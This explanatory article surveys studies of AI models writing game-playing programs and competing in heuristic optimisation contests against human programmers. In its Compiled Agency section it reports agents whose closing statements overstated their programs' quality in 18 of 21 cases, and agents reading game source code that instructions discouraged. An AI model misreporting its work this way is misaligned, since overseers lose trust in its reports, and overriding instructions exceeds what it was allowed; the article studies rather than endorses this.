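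Claude Sonnet 4.5 read its rival's code in nearly every round and won slightly fewer rounds than before. GPT-5 read the code in only about two rounds per tournament, yet it gained 7.8 points. Reading it in two rounds may have been enough if the rival's basic strategy changed little, especially if GPT-5 saved notes. Every round that one of the three models gains, another must lose, so GPT-5 could have gained because it used the code well or because the other two damaged their own programs by reacting to what they read.

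Chance could also account for the change. Rounds within a tournament tend to go the same way, so the 300 rounds each model played across 20 tournaments are closer to 20 independent observations than to 300. If the share of rounds a model wins has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across tournaments, the standard error of its average is 30/√20, or about 7 points. The results with hidden code also have sampling error, which adds to the uncertainty in the change. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5 gained anything from the code, but it does show that frequently reading a rival's program doesn't guarantee a large benefit.

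### Rebuilding the opponent from its moves

In most contests, a model can't see its rival's code and can only watch what the program does. In RevengeBench, models rebuild a hidden program from records of its behaviour. Rahmani and colleagues also tested whether it helped models to write probes, which are opponents designed to make the hidden program reveal how it works. GPT-5 wrote a snake that avoided walls and stayed alive, so that the hidden program would meet many situations. GPT-5.4 mini often submitted a probe that stood still.

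Probes improved the reconstruction in 16 of 20 model-game combinations, but the average improvement was only 0.013 on the 0-to-1 distance scale. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained the most, at 0.052. Better tools and more reasoning helped more. GPT-5.5, working at high effort in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, removed 83% of the starting distance, compared with 72% for GPT-5, the best model with the simpler scaffold.

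Rahmani and colleagues then tested whether a reconstruction of an opponent's code helps a model win. A challenger model wrote a program to beat a fixed target and revised it over five rounds of 30 games each, seeing the results after every round. In the blind condition, it knew only the rules of the game. In the recovered condition, it also had a reconstruction of the target's code, and in the full-code condition, it had the actual code. The challengers were GPT-5, a smaller OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They faced 20 targets, five from each CodeClash arena except poker and Core War. Because the targets never changed, a higher win rate could only come from a better challenger, unlike in the visible-code experiment.

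For all five challengers, the average win rate was lowest when they played blind, higher with the reconstruction, and highest with the real code. GPT-5's results were nearly the same in all three conditions. The real code gave it a large advantage at first, but this shrank towards zero over the five rounds because its blind programs caught up. The advantage lasted for DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, whose blind programs barely improved. An imperfect copy of a rival's program can evidently be useful, mostly to a model that would otherwise have trouble finding a good strategy.

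To show that weaker players gain more, Rahmani and colleagues also correlated each challenger's gain with its blind win rate across targets. With the real code, the correlations ranged from −0.41 to −0.81. Part of this is automatic because the gain is the informed win rate minus the blind one, so bad luck in the blind games lowers the blind win rate and raises the gain. If luck moved the win rates as much as real differences between targets did, even useless information would produce a correlation of about −0.5. The contrast between GPT-5 and the weaker models is better evidence that weaker players gain more.

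The weaker models may have used the code to improve their own programs rather than to understand their opponent. Every target was among the 15 strongest of 40 programs in its arena, so a model that couldn't write a good Halite player could borrow from the one it was given. A control group given the code of a different strong program would show how much of the gain came from knowing the opponent.

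The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Rahmani and colleagues chose the targets with the most faithful reconstructions, and a typical reconstruction would probably help less. But they also told the challengers to write a robust program first and warned them against fragile exploits, which may have limited how much the real code helped. The design calls for 900 tournaments, but the paper reports 540 in one place and 720 in another, so some combinations may be missing.

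### Evolving against every earlier winner

A program can also become good against opponents without its author studying any of them. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, modify Core War programs at every step of a long search, and kept the changes that worked.

In Core War, competing programs typically share a ring of 8,000 memory cells, each holding one instruction that any program can overwrite. A program crashes when it tries to execute a data cell, so some programs try to win by scattering data cells through memory, where the opponent may run into one. Others copy themselves to many places or scan for the opponent before attacking.

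The search begins with a single program. In round 1 it looks for a program that beats the starting one, in round 2 for one that does well in a battle against both, and so on. Earlier winners stay in the pool unchanged. Within a round, the software picks a program and prompts GPT-4.1 mini to modify its code in ways that might improve it. A simulator then scores the result. The software sorts programs by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best one of each type, so an unusual program can survive long enough to lead to a better one. The search did worse when it kept only the single best program.

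A program scores more by surviving longer and by eliminating others. A battle between N programs distributes N points evenly over its length, and the surviving programs split them equally at each moment. If one of two programs crashes halfway through, each earns 0.5 points in the first half and the survivor earns another 1 in the second, for a final score of 1.5 to 0.5.

Kumar and colleagues first ran a separate search against each of 294 programs written by people, with 1,000 attempts per search. A program that GPT-4.1 mini wrote without any search beat 1.7% of the human programs on average. After the searches, at least one of the evolved programs could beat or tie with 283 of the 294 (96.3%), but a single evolved program beat or tied with only 27.9% on average. A developer who tunes a program against one rival can expect most of what beats that rival to fail against the next.

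Facing all the earlier winners made the programs more versatile. The researchers ran the full method 96 times from different starting programs and tested each winner against 317 human-written programs that the search had not used as opponents. On average, winners from later rounds beat or tied with more of these programs. The best program they present beat 254 of the 317 (80%) and lost to 49, but it was picked from a large number of evolved programs and doesn't represent what a run usually produces. There were also 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles among the winners when each new program faced up to ten earlier winners than when it faced only the latest.

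The gains therefore carried over to unseen human opponents. Memorised programs are unlikely to explain them, since GPT-4.1 mini did so badly without the search. *Digital Red Queen*, Sakana AI's account for general readers of its project with MIT, stresses that the method never optimises directly against the large human collection.

But GPT-4.1 mini contributed little that looks like reasoning about an opponent. It saw the program it was changing but not the battle results. Larger models did not do significantly better in early trials. Most of the adaptation came from the simulator and the growing pool of rivals. The models in CodeClash had the software to run a small version of this search, but they often submitted changes without testing them.

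### Playing well and writing a good player

Models can be good at reading opponents when they choose each move themselves. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg et al., 2026) compared four models with 411 people at rock-paper-scissors. Each game had 300 rounds against one of 15 bots. Some bots followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever beats the player's last move. Others tracked the player's habits and countered the predicted next move. A player who chooses at random wins a third of the rounds on average against any bot, so winning much more than that over many rounds requires finding a pattern.

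Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did. Against the fixed-rule bots, these models mostly found the pattern sooner, and people who kept playing reached similar win rates. Neither people nor models did much better than chance against the most complex of these bots. Against the two hardest adaptive bots, people won less than a third of their rounds because the bots exploited their habits, while the three models won slightly more than a third. The smaller gpt-oss-120b did not win more often than people, and its win rate fell as the games went on.

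Wang and colleagues, who all worked at Google during the study, then looked at how people's and models' methods differed. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model writes many candidate programs and the software keeps the best. The best programs here were short and accurately predicted a player's next move. The program that fitted people counted how often the opponent had played each move, which takes three numbers. The programs for the two Gemini models counted how often the opponent played each move after each previous move, which takes nine, and the program for GPT-5.1 used 27.

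The larger table can make a big difference. Suppose a bot always goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. It plays each move a third of the time, so a player who only counts moves sees no pattern. A player who tracks which move follows which will soon see that paper comes after rock, and can win nearly every round. Wang and colleagues stress that the fitted programs are only hypotheses about how the players think, but the programs match the results.

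These findings may not conflict with the poor record of model-written programs in the delivery market and CodeClash, partly because the bots are much simpler than a Halite program. A table of 27 numbers captures much of how a rock-paper-scissors opponent plays, and any competent programmer could write code to fill it in. That code would even have an advantage over gpt-oss-120b, because its memory would not get worse over 300 rounds. In a larger game, a programmer has to decide in advance which of a rival's many habits are worth tracking. The delivery tournament's ModelOpponent baseline, for example, assumes that its rival's vans are like its own. A model playing the game could notice that the assumption was wrong and drop it.

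The feedback also differs. A rock-paper-scissors player learns the result of every move immediately and has 300 chances to adjust to the same opponent. The author of a program usually gets a file of finished games and has to work out which decision lost them. The aims can differ as well. The best approach against one predictable bot is to exploit its weakness as hard as possible, but a program that enters a tournament has to survive many rivals, and the Core War specialists show how badly narrow exploits work against other opponents.

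The AlphaEvolve result suggests that these systems can write an opponent model in code. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote programs that predicted other players' moves at least as well as a neural network the researchers trained for the purpose. Like GPT-4.1 mini in Core War, it had help from a search that scored each attempt and discarded the failures. The programs also only had to predict moves in recorded games, not win games.

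None of these experiments had the same model both play a game and write a program to play it against the same opponents. The rock-paper-scissors bots would make that comparison easy. If GPT-5.1's programs lost to bots that GPT-5.1 beats when it plays directly, the difficulty would lie in turning skill into code. If the programs did as well as the model, the losses in other experiments would more likely be due to the size of the games and the quality of the feedback.

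## Can AI agents overtake human-written programs with enough practice?

CodeClash's ratings compare its models only with one another. In late 2025, the researchers also tested a model against a program written by a skilled human, and the model won no games. Eleven months later, in another benchmark, the best AI agent placed first against human entries in six of the twelve games. The models had improved by then, but the later agents also had many more chances to practise.

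### A bot that never lost

Yang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 against a human-written program in RobotRumble, one of CodeClash's arenas. Claude was the highest-rated of the eight models in that arena. Its opponent was entropicdrifter's gigachad, the best open-source program on RobotRumble's public leaderboard as of 31 October 2025. The two played ten tournaments of 15 rounds, with 250 games in each round. Claude could revise its program before every round, while gigachad never changed. Claude's programs won none of the 37,500 games.

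The paper's abstract generalizes this to say that top models lose every round to expert programmers. The evidence is one model playing one game against one bot, and the researchers acknowledge that the sample is limited. They used RobotRumble because the other arenas lacked either a leaderboard or ranked programs with open code.

A match this one-sided is also poor practice. If an edit makes Claude's robots survive twice as long but they still lose, the win rate stays at zero, just as it would if the edit had done nothing. To notice the improvement, a model would have to study the game logs for smaller signs of progress, which the models in CodeClash often failed to do.

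### Climbing a ladder

A ladder gives a model opponents closer to its own level. For CC:Ladder, Yang and colleagues collected 58 human-written RobotRumble programs and 264 Core War programs. They ranked the programs by playing every pair against each other and fitting Elo ratings to the results.

A model starts with a copy of the weakest program and plays seven rounds against each opponent, and it can edit its code before every round. It advances if it wins at least three rounds, including the last. The researchers call this stricter than requiring a majority, but a model can lose the first four rounds and still advance. They wanted to allow for rounds in which a model temporarily damages its own program. The model keeps its code when it advances, and the climb ends at the first opponent it can't get past. Its score is the rank of the strongest program it beat in the best of five attempts.

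These are the best ranks of three models in a smaller comparison with three attempts each, beside their ratings from the main CodeClash tournaments:

| Model | RobotRumble rank (of 58) | RobotRumble rating | Core War rank (of 264) | Core War rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43 | 1423 | 205 | 1641 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54 | 1044 | 233 | 1043 |
| GPT-5 mini | 57 | 1092 | 260 | 926 |

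It is unclear whether rank 1 is the strongest program or the weakest. Yang and colleagues write that their ranking runs from weakest to strongest, and they count a move from 43 to 44 as a slight improvement. On that reading, GPT-5 mini beat all but one of the human programs in RobotRumble and all but four in Core War. But Claude Sonnet 4.5's RobotRumble rating is 331 points higher than GPT-5 mini's, so it should win about 87% of tournaments between them, and it would be odd for it to finish 14 places lower. The same reading would also put the three models in the reverse order of their ratings in Core War, although the researchers describe the two sets of results as broadly consistent.

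Rank 1 is therefore much more likely to be the strongest program. If so, Claude Sonnet 4.5 overtook 16 of the 58 RobotRumble programs and 60 of the 264 Core War programs, roughly the weakest quarter of each field. GPT-5 mini overtook two programs in RobotRumble and five in Core War.

The table comes from a check on whether the scaffold had held the models back. The researchers repeated the climbs with SWE-agent, which adds a file editor, a view of the folder structure and a code search to the bare command line. Four of the six best ranks stayed the same, and the other two changed by one and two places. The models rarely used the extra search and navigation tools. The check kept the same number of rounds and the same loss of memory between them, so it can't show whether more practice would have helped.

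Two models stopped at the same Core War program with both scaffolds, which suggests that a few particular opponents block progress. A model that can't beat one awkward program never plays the next, which it might have beaten. Any ladder that ends at the first failure has this weakness, especially in a game like Core War, where programs often beat each other in cycles.

### Twelve games from a student contest

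AAArena, the October 2026 benchmark that already provided some evidence on learning from defeats, has a much larger field of human-written programs. Every year the Tsinghua University Agent Competition publishes the rules of a new game. Contestants write programs to play it, test them against opponents they choose, and compete for places on a leaderboard. Kaisen Yang and colleagues collected 12 of these games and 1,920 of the contestants' programs. Some people entered several versions, so there are fewer authors than programs.

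The games vary a lot. In Pacman, two players collect beans in a maze and lay mines to hinder each other. In LostSpace, several players search a shrinking map for keys and try to escape. In AquaWar, each player commands a team of fish whose identities the other player has to guess. AntWar and AntWar2 are tower-defence games in which players choose between spending money on towers now and saving it for later. In LOTA, each player controls a hero who fights alongside units marching down fixed lanes.

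An agent gets the rules, the software for writing a player, instructions for reading replays, the leaderboard and the code of the human program that ranked 40th. The agent can't see any other opponent's code. When an agent's conversation grows too long, the scaffold condenses it, so agents keep notes in files.

Each agent has 128 match credits and 16 full evaluations to use as it chooses, with no limit on time or on how much text the model can process. It can use up to eight credits at once, each on a different opponent. In Dorado, for example, GLM-5.3 used its credits in 16 batches of eight and rose from 41st place to second. A run ends early if the agent's program reaches first place.

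Claude Opus 5.5 worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, and the other six models worked in OpenAI's Codex. Each model played each game in three separate runs. These are the median final places:

| Game | Human programs | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol | GLM-5.3 | Qwen 3.8 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | LongCat 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman | 44 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
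| SnakeGo | 141 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Rollman | 64 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MoneCraft | 112 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| AntWar | 114 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| LostSpace | 111 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 77 |
| AquaWar | 170 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33 |
| Generals | 197 | 10 | 13 | 17 | 10 | 17 | 23 | 58 |
| Dorado | 323 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 16 | 3 | 156 |
| Miracle | 253 | 6 | 20 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 24 | 18 |
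| LOTA | 200 | 15 | 22 | 22 | 25 | 22 | 22 | 74 |
| AntWar2 | 191 | 5 | 34 | 9 | 6 | 19 | 25 | 31 |

Opus 5.5 came first in six games and finished in the top 8% of the field in every game. No model came first in the other six games. LongCat 2.0, the weakest of the seven models, finished in the top half of most fields but placed below 40th in four games. Submitting the reference program unchanged would presumably have done better.

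First place here means having a higher rating than every human program, which doesn't require beating the human leader. The rating depends on results against the whole pool, and the leader loses some games to weaker opponents. A program that lost to the leader and beat everyone else would usually rank first.

The agents could also test against the finished human programs and see results for each opponent in every full evaluation, while the people who wrote those programs could not revise them in response. Kaisen Yang and colleagues point out that the scores therefore do not measure performance against unseen opponents. The benchmark could have reserved part of the pool for the final rating. Tuning to such a large pool probably helps against other opponents too, as facing varied rivals did for Kumar and colleagues' Core War programs. But some of the agents' advantage over the top human entries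 may come from knowing which programs they had to beat.

### What separated good runs from bad

The researchers suggest that agents struggle with complicated rules. They rewrote every game's rules in a common formal language and counted the elements. Go has 501, Pacman 1,127, chess 1,551 and AntWar2 6,368. Agents reached first place in five of the six games with the shortest rules and in one of the six with the longest.

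The number of human programs explains the results as well as rule length does. The six games with the shortest rules also have the smallest pools, so dividing the games by pool size gives the same two groups. The games that an agent topped average 107 human programs, and the others average 213. The best of 213 programs is likely to be harder to beat than the best of 107, even if the rules are equally long. A game with very short rules can also be extremely hard to play well, as Go is. Separating the two explanations would require testing agents on games with long rules and few entrants, or on the same game with pools of different sizes.

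The researchers used GLM-5.3 for experiments on how agents should practise, because they had complete logs of its runs. Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, sponsored the work. In one experiment, the agent either chose its own practice opponents, worked its way up from the 30th-ranked program, met random opponents, or met only the top four. Practice against the top four produced the lowest rating in all three games tested. If the choice of opponents made no difference, one of the four methods would come last in all three games about one time in 16, so the result is suggestive. It also fits Claude Sonnet 4.5's problem with gigachad, since an agent learns little from repeated heavy defeats.

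The comparison between choosing freely and working upwards is less informative. Working upwards did better by 31 points in Pacman and 131 in AntWar, and worse by 34 in Miracle, but some runs of GLM-5.3 under the same conditions differed by more. Most of the differences in an experiment on batch size, in which testing two or four opponents at a time did best, are also smaller than the gaps between some runs.

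Using more tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, did not guarantee a better place. Over the 12 games, Qwen 3.8 used 1,454 million tokens and came first in three, while GPT-6 Sol used 260 million and came first in four. Opus 5.5 used 737 million.

The agents' programs also differ in the methods they use. Software sorted the decision-making code in all 84 final programs into six types. Hand-written rules and scoring formulas made up 79% of the code on average. Lookahead search, which simulates future moves before choosing one, made up more than 10% in only seven programs, all for AntWar, AntWar2 or Generals. Opus 5.5 relied least on fixed rules (47% of its code). Within a game, programs with fewer fixed rules tended to have higher ratings, but the correlation was weak (0.35 on average) and may only reflect stronger models writing more varied code.

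### Starting from an empty file

Agents in CodeClash and AAArena begin with working code that somebody else wrote. In *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026), agents start with an empty file, a description of a game, a raw interface to it and ordinary programming tools. They get no sample player, no framework for writing one and no stated time limit. Each agent works alone in one session. Whatever program is in the file at the end is tested on maps or starting positions that the agent has not seen, and it plays without any help from the model.

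One of the three main games is a roguelike, a type of game in which the player explores a dangerous, randomly generated world. Huang and Xiao wrote it themselves and never published it, so no model could have read a solution in its training data. The other two are StarCraft II, a real-time war game, and Freeciv, a free, turn-based game modelled on Civilization, in which players build empires.

Results improved sharply between model generations. On the roguelike, Claude Opus 4.8's programs completed 39.0% of the exam games, compared with 84.8% for Claude Fable 5's and 97.9% for those of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

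StarCraft II has ten levels of computer opponent, and Elite is the hardest at which the computer has no unfair advantages. At Elite, Opus 4.8's programs won no games, Fable 5's won 59% of theirs, and GPT-6 Astra's three programs won 12, 16 and 16 out of 16. At the top level, Cheater: Insane, the computer has advantages that an ordinary player doesn't. Fable 5's programs won no games at that level, while GPT-6 Astra's three programs won 16, 5 and 12 out of 16.

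In Freeciv, Fable 5 won an average of 4.7% of its games against one opponent at normal difficulty, while GPT-6 Astra's three programs won all 48 of theirs.

These results don't show that the agents would beat the best human-written programs. The agents played against the computer players that come with each game, which developers generally write to give customers a reasonable match. Tournament bots such as gigachad are written to beat other bots. Huang and Xiao's study is stronger evidence of what agents can build without human help and how much practice contributes.

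On the roguelike, programs written in one go averaged at most 27% for any model. Giving agents a detailed specification and time to work, but no game to test on, changed little. Access to the game while developing a program added between 10 and 78 percentage points, depending on the model. The LLMs in the EPFL delivery tournament mostly lacked such access, which may have lowered their scores considerably.

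A program's strength also depends on the opponents it practised against. GPT-6 Astra's best program from the Cheater: Insane level won 59 of 60 games across all ten levels. The model's programs from the Elite level won at most one of six games at Cheater: Insane.

### When practice stops helping

Huang and Xiao saved every version of the agents' programs and later tested thousands of them on the hidden exam. On the roguelike, the strongest models' programs reached nine-tenths of their final score within the first quarter to two-fifths of a session. Early on, a better version often solved games that no earlier version had. By the last third of a session, nearly all the gains came from recovering games that an earlier version had solved but a later edit had lost. GLM-5.3's extended runs in AAArena levelled off similarly.

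The most extreme example comes from Freeciv, where one GPT-5.6 Sol agent worked for about 190 hours and played about 300 versions of its program until the researchers stopped it. The program won none of its 16 exam games. Two other sessions with the same model and settings produced programs that won 12 and 16.

Agents did investigate problems carefully. In one StarCraft II session, an agent noticed that it had won a match just before time ran out. It replayed the match with extra logging and found that its army had no record of where the enemy's buildings were, so the soldiers were wandering. The agent added an organised search of the map, and the next win took 67% less game time. The finished program won 14 of its 16 exam games.

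A correct diagnosis is not always enough to win, though. In a Freeciv session, five newly built groups of settlers vanished, and the agent twice blamed enemy attacks and added escorts. It then learned from a line in the log that the settlers had disbanded for lack of food. The agent fixed the problem and confirmed the fix in a replay, but the finished program won only two of 16 games.

The agents were worse at checking the finished product. In 65 of the 91 roguelike sessions that an agent ended on its own, its last round of tests used only starting positions it had tried before. A program can pass such tests because earlier edits tuned it to those positions. The agents' closing statements about their programs were too optimistic in 18 of 21 cases.

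To test whether this habit matters, Huang and Xiao paused sessions partway through and continued each one in two copies, one with the old test positions and one with new ones. With Fable 5, the copy with new positions produced the better program in all nine pairs that finished, by an average of 12.4 percentage points; three other pairs did not finish. Opus 5 showed no clear benefit over 12 pairs, but most of its programs were already close to perfect when the sessions split. Sonnet 5 also showed no clear benefit, and some of its copies never used the new tests. New test positions can help an agent that uses them and still has room to improve, though the evidence comes from one model and one game.

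In 30 of 292 roguelike sessions, the agent read the game's source code although the instructions discouraged it. Reading it gave these agents no measurable advantage in the exam.

Huang and Xiao grade an agent's last version, the one a customer would receive, whereas AAArena scores its best. On the roguelike, the last version usually scored almost as well as the best. But twelve minutes into one StarCraft II session, GPT-6 Astra had a program that scored 16 out of 16, and its final program scored 12 out of 16.

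### The gap after a year

The newest models in these benchmarks no longer trail human-written programs by the large gap seen in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won no games against a leading human program, and it probably outranked only the weakest quarter of two fields of human-written programs. Opus 5.5 ranked first in six such fields and near the top in the others. Neither study tested Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which are newer.

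It is harder to say how much of the change came from better models. Sonnet 4.5 had at most 450 commands per tournament, spread over 15 separate rounds, while the AAArena agents worked in one session for as long as they liked and could measure their progress against the whole field. AAArena tested no model from 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the gigachad match with a model from 2026. Compiled Agency gave each generation of models the same task, and the rising scores suggest that the models improved a great deal. Its comparison of agents with and without a game to test on shows that practice also matters.

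Human programs still lead in half of the Tsinghua games. The lead is small in Dorado, where only one of 323 human programs rated above the best agents' programs, and larger in LOTA, where 14 human programs stayed ahead of Opus 5.5. People may have lost their lead in contests where programs don't play against an opponent. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* reports that an OpenAI system finished ahead of some of the world's best competitive programmers at the 2026 AtCoder finals.

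## Have models caught up with people at open-ended optimisation?

Models have caught up with people in contests that last from a few hours to two days, and the best systems are now ahead. In heuristic contests run by the Japanese company AtCoder, contestants look for the best solution they can find to a problem that is too hard to solve exactly. A Polish programmer narrowly beat OpenAI's system in the 2025 world final, but OpenAI's system won the 2026 final by a wide margin. These contests test the kind of optimisation that the delivery market also required, but contestants don't have to outbid a rival. They also get an exact score for every attempt, which the models in the delivery market did not, and an AI system can make far more attempts than a person can.

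### One problem and a score

A heuristic contest sets a single new problem. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) reports that AtCoder holds 10 to 18 of these contests a year. Each has about 1,000 entrants and lasts either about four hours or one to two weeks. Contestants submit a program, and AtCoder runs it on 50 to 300 hidden inputs, usually allowing 2 to 10 seconds for each. Its score appears on a live leaderboard, and contestants can submit better versions until the contest ends.

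Contestants don't have to submit a program to find out whether it has improved. AtCoder provides software that generates practice inputs and displays what a program did with them. The tool for one contest can produce as many inputs as a contestant wants, animate a solution turn by turn, and let the contestant build a solution by hand.

ALE-Bench is a collection of 40 past contest problems for testing AI systems. One of them closely resembles the route planning in the delivery market. The program receives many pickup and delivery pairs on a grid. It has two seconds to choose a required number of them and plan a short tour that makes every pickup before its delivery. The length of the tour doesn't depend on what the other contestants do, so a change that shortens it is always an improvement.

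### Machines that build machines

AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 (AHC 058) took place over four hours on 14 December 2025. In its problem, "Apple Incremental Game", the program has 500 turns to finish with as many apples as possible. There are ten series of machines with four levels each. A machine at the lowest level produces apples, and a machine at any higher level produces machines of the level below. On each turn, the program can use apples to strengthen one machine.

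A simplified version shows why timing matters. Suppose an apple machine makes one apple per turn, and a builder makes one apple machine per turn, which starts work on the next turn. With 10 turns left, buying an apple machine yields 10 apples, while buying a builder yields 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 45. With 3 turns left they yield 3 each, and with 2 turns left the apple machine is better. In the real problem, costs also vary greatly between machines, and every apple spent now delays a later purchase. With 40 machines to choose from and the option of buying nothing, there are up to 41⁵⁰⁰ plans, a number with 807 digits. Many of these plans are unaffordable, but the rest are still far too many to check.

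The problem's author, who competes as itigo, compared six ways of solving it in *AHC 058 解説* (itigo, 2025), a set of slides whose title means "AHC 058 commentary". These are the scores and the places they would have earned:

| Method | Score (millions) | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Simple greedy rule | 454.9 | 680 |
| Simulated annealing | 828.0 | 46 |
| Stronger greedy rule | 831.4 | 31 |
| Stronger greedy rule, then simulated annealing | 843.1 | 12 |
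| Beam search | 844.0 | 10 |
| Beam search, then simulated annealing | 846.3 | 5 |

A greedy rule makes whichever purchase looks best at the moment. The stronger rule tries every possible target machine, reaching it as fast as possible and then putting everything into that machine's series. It keeps the best result.

Simulated annealing starts with a complete plan and tries random changes, such as swapping two purchases. It keeps every change that raises the score and also some that lower it, accepting a loss of L points with probability e^(−L/T). The "temperature" T falls as the program runs. The program accepts a change that loses 10 points 61% of the time at T = 20, but only 0.7% of the time at T = 2. Accepting losses early lets it escape from a plan that no small change can improve.

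Beam search builds plans one turn at a time, extending each plan it holds in every possible way and keeping only the results it estimates to be best. itigo's version kept 5,000 plans and merged those with the same purchases in a different order. It estimated a plan's value as the number of apples it would end with if the program bought nothing more.

Annealing is good at timing purchases but bad at choosing which series to invest in, because the most productive series are also the most expensive and switching to one means changing many purchases at once. Beam search chooses the series well but undervalues investments that pay off late, which makes sense given that its estimate ignores future purchases. Using beam search for the overall plan and annealing for the details gave the best result of the six. Only 0.4% separated fifth place from twelfth.

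### How ALE-Agent won

ALE-Agent, a system from Sakana AI, won AHC 058, finishing ahead of 804 people. It had entered earlier contests with AtCoder's permission. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reported that ALE-Agent came 21st among more than 1,000 people in May 2025.

ALE-Agent has several language models write many programs in parallel. It runs the programs, keeps the best, summarises what the results suggest about the problem, and adds those summaries to the prompts for the next programs. In four hours it made 2,654 calls to GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Gemini 3 Pro, a combined rate of about one every three seconds. The run cost about $1,300, including about $1,000 for the models. The agent's first submission, two hours into the contest, put it first on the leaderboard. It then traded the lead with a contestant called yosupo,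 regained it after about two and a half hours, and held it until the end.

Its winning program followed the familiar pattern of building a plan greedily and then improving it by annealing, but it had two unusual features. The greedy part valued machines that were not yet running as if they were, which Sakana AI calls "virtual power". Besides small changes, the annealing part could make three kinds of large change that rebuilt much of the plan greedily. These let it move from one series of machines to another, which itigo's annealing program had trouble doing. The program also ran fast because the agent had found a quick way to simulate the game and stored many results in tables.

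itigo, whose real name is Hiroomi Nochide, had expected the problem to be hard for language models because a good greedy method depends on insight from experiments. After reading the agent's logs, he said that this insight never appeared and that people had still done better on the greedy part. The agent had made up for it by trying a vast number of promising patterns, one of which was an annealing method he had not foreseen. Yoichi Iwata, who runs the heuristic contests at AtCoder, said that ALE-Agent had previously tended to do well with the expected methods by implementing and tuning them better than other contestants.

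Although ALE-Agent has won a contest, Sakana AI puts its rating over all its contests at 2592, which would rank 66th among active users. Even that rating may overstate its ability, because AtCoder's system rewards high scores without penalising low ones. Imajuku and colleagues, most of whom work at Sakana AI or AtCoder, found that this makes AI systems look more consistent than they are. In their tests, o4-mini's rating would have placed it in the top 11.8% of people. But it reached a performance of 1600, a good result on AtCoder's scale, on only 32.5% of problems, compared with 56.2% for people with similar ratings.

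The human contestants probably had less help from AI than programmers usually do. AtCoder forbids some uses of generative AI in its regular heuristic contests, under rules dated June 2025.

### The finals of 2025 and 2026

The World Tour Finals bring together the strongest contestants of the year. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025) gives the rules for the first of the two finals with an OpenAI entry. Contestants had ten hours to work on one problem and had to wait at least five minutes between submissions. After the contest, AtCoder tested each contestant's last submission on new inputs, so a program tuned to the inputs behind the live leaderboard could have dropped in the final ranking.

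Przemysław Dębiak, a former OpenAI employee known as Psyho, scored 1,812,272,558,909 points, and OpenAI's system scored 1,654,675,725,406, according to Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* (2025). Dębiak's 9.5% lead can't be compared with the 0.4% in AHC 058, because the size of a lead depends on how a problem scores solutions. The system finished ahead of every other human finalist. It ran without human help, and The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that it lost the lead, regained it, and lost it again to Dębiak at the last moment. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) compares the model to o3 and reports that everyone used identical hardware supplied by AtCoder.

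The next final, in July 2026, lasted two days. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) announced an exhibition match against an OpenAI agent, with an extra 600,000 yen for anyone who beat it and came first. Nobody won the bonus. Understanding AI reports that the organisers had chosen a problem designed to help people and that OpenAI's system still won easily. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed that this was hard to predict. He was not one of the 12 people profiled in AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists* (2026), so OpenAI's system did not face the previous year's winner. The field was still very strong. It included yosupo, and its lowest-rated member was rated 2904, more than 300 points above ALE-Agent.

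The rules closed submissions from 22:00 to 08:00. A person has to sleep during some of those hours, so a system that kept working through the night would have had an advantage that it did not have in the ten-hour final.

The following day, OpenAI's system entered the algorithm division, where each problem has a correct answer and contestants must find a method fast enough to compute it. In 2025 OpenAI's models were not good enough to take part. In 2026 the system solved all five problems in seven hours, including two that no person solved. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that it scored 8,300 points and the runner-up 4,300. One problem took the system about three hours. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said the system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6, with no internet access and a small harness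 that scales up the computing it uses. He also said that OpenAI could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

Nvidia's system won a similar contest a few weeks later, the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, an algorithm contest for school students. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that the system scored 535.4 out of 600. The best human score was 498.27.

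### What feedback and a larger budget add

ALE-Bench gives the most direct evidence of how much models gain from feedback. Imajuku and colleagues first had models write a program in essentially one attempt, with retries only when the code failed to run. They then let four of the models work on each problem for four hours and gave them a score after every version. Performance is AtCoder's measure of how well a contestant did in one contest. It typically runs from 0 to 3500, and the average contestant scores 1260. The table shows three of the four models. The fourth, DeepSeek R1, also gained more than 400 points from the longer runs.

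| Model | One attempt | Cost per problem | Four hours with scores | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 841 | $0.04 | 1520 | $7.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 832 | $0.47 | 1352 | $11.13 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 769 | $0.01 | 1217 | $2.14 |

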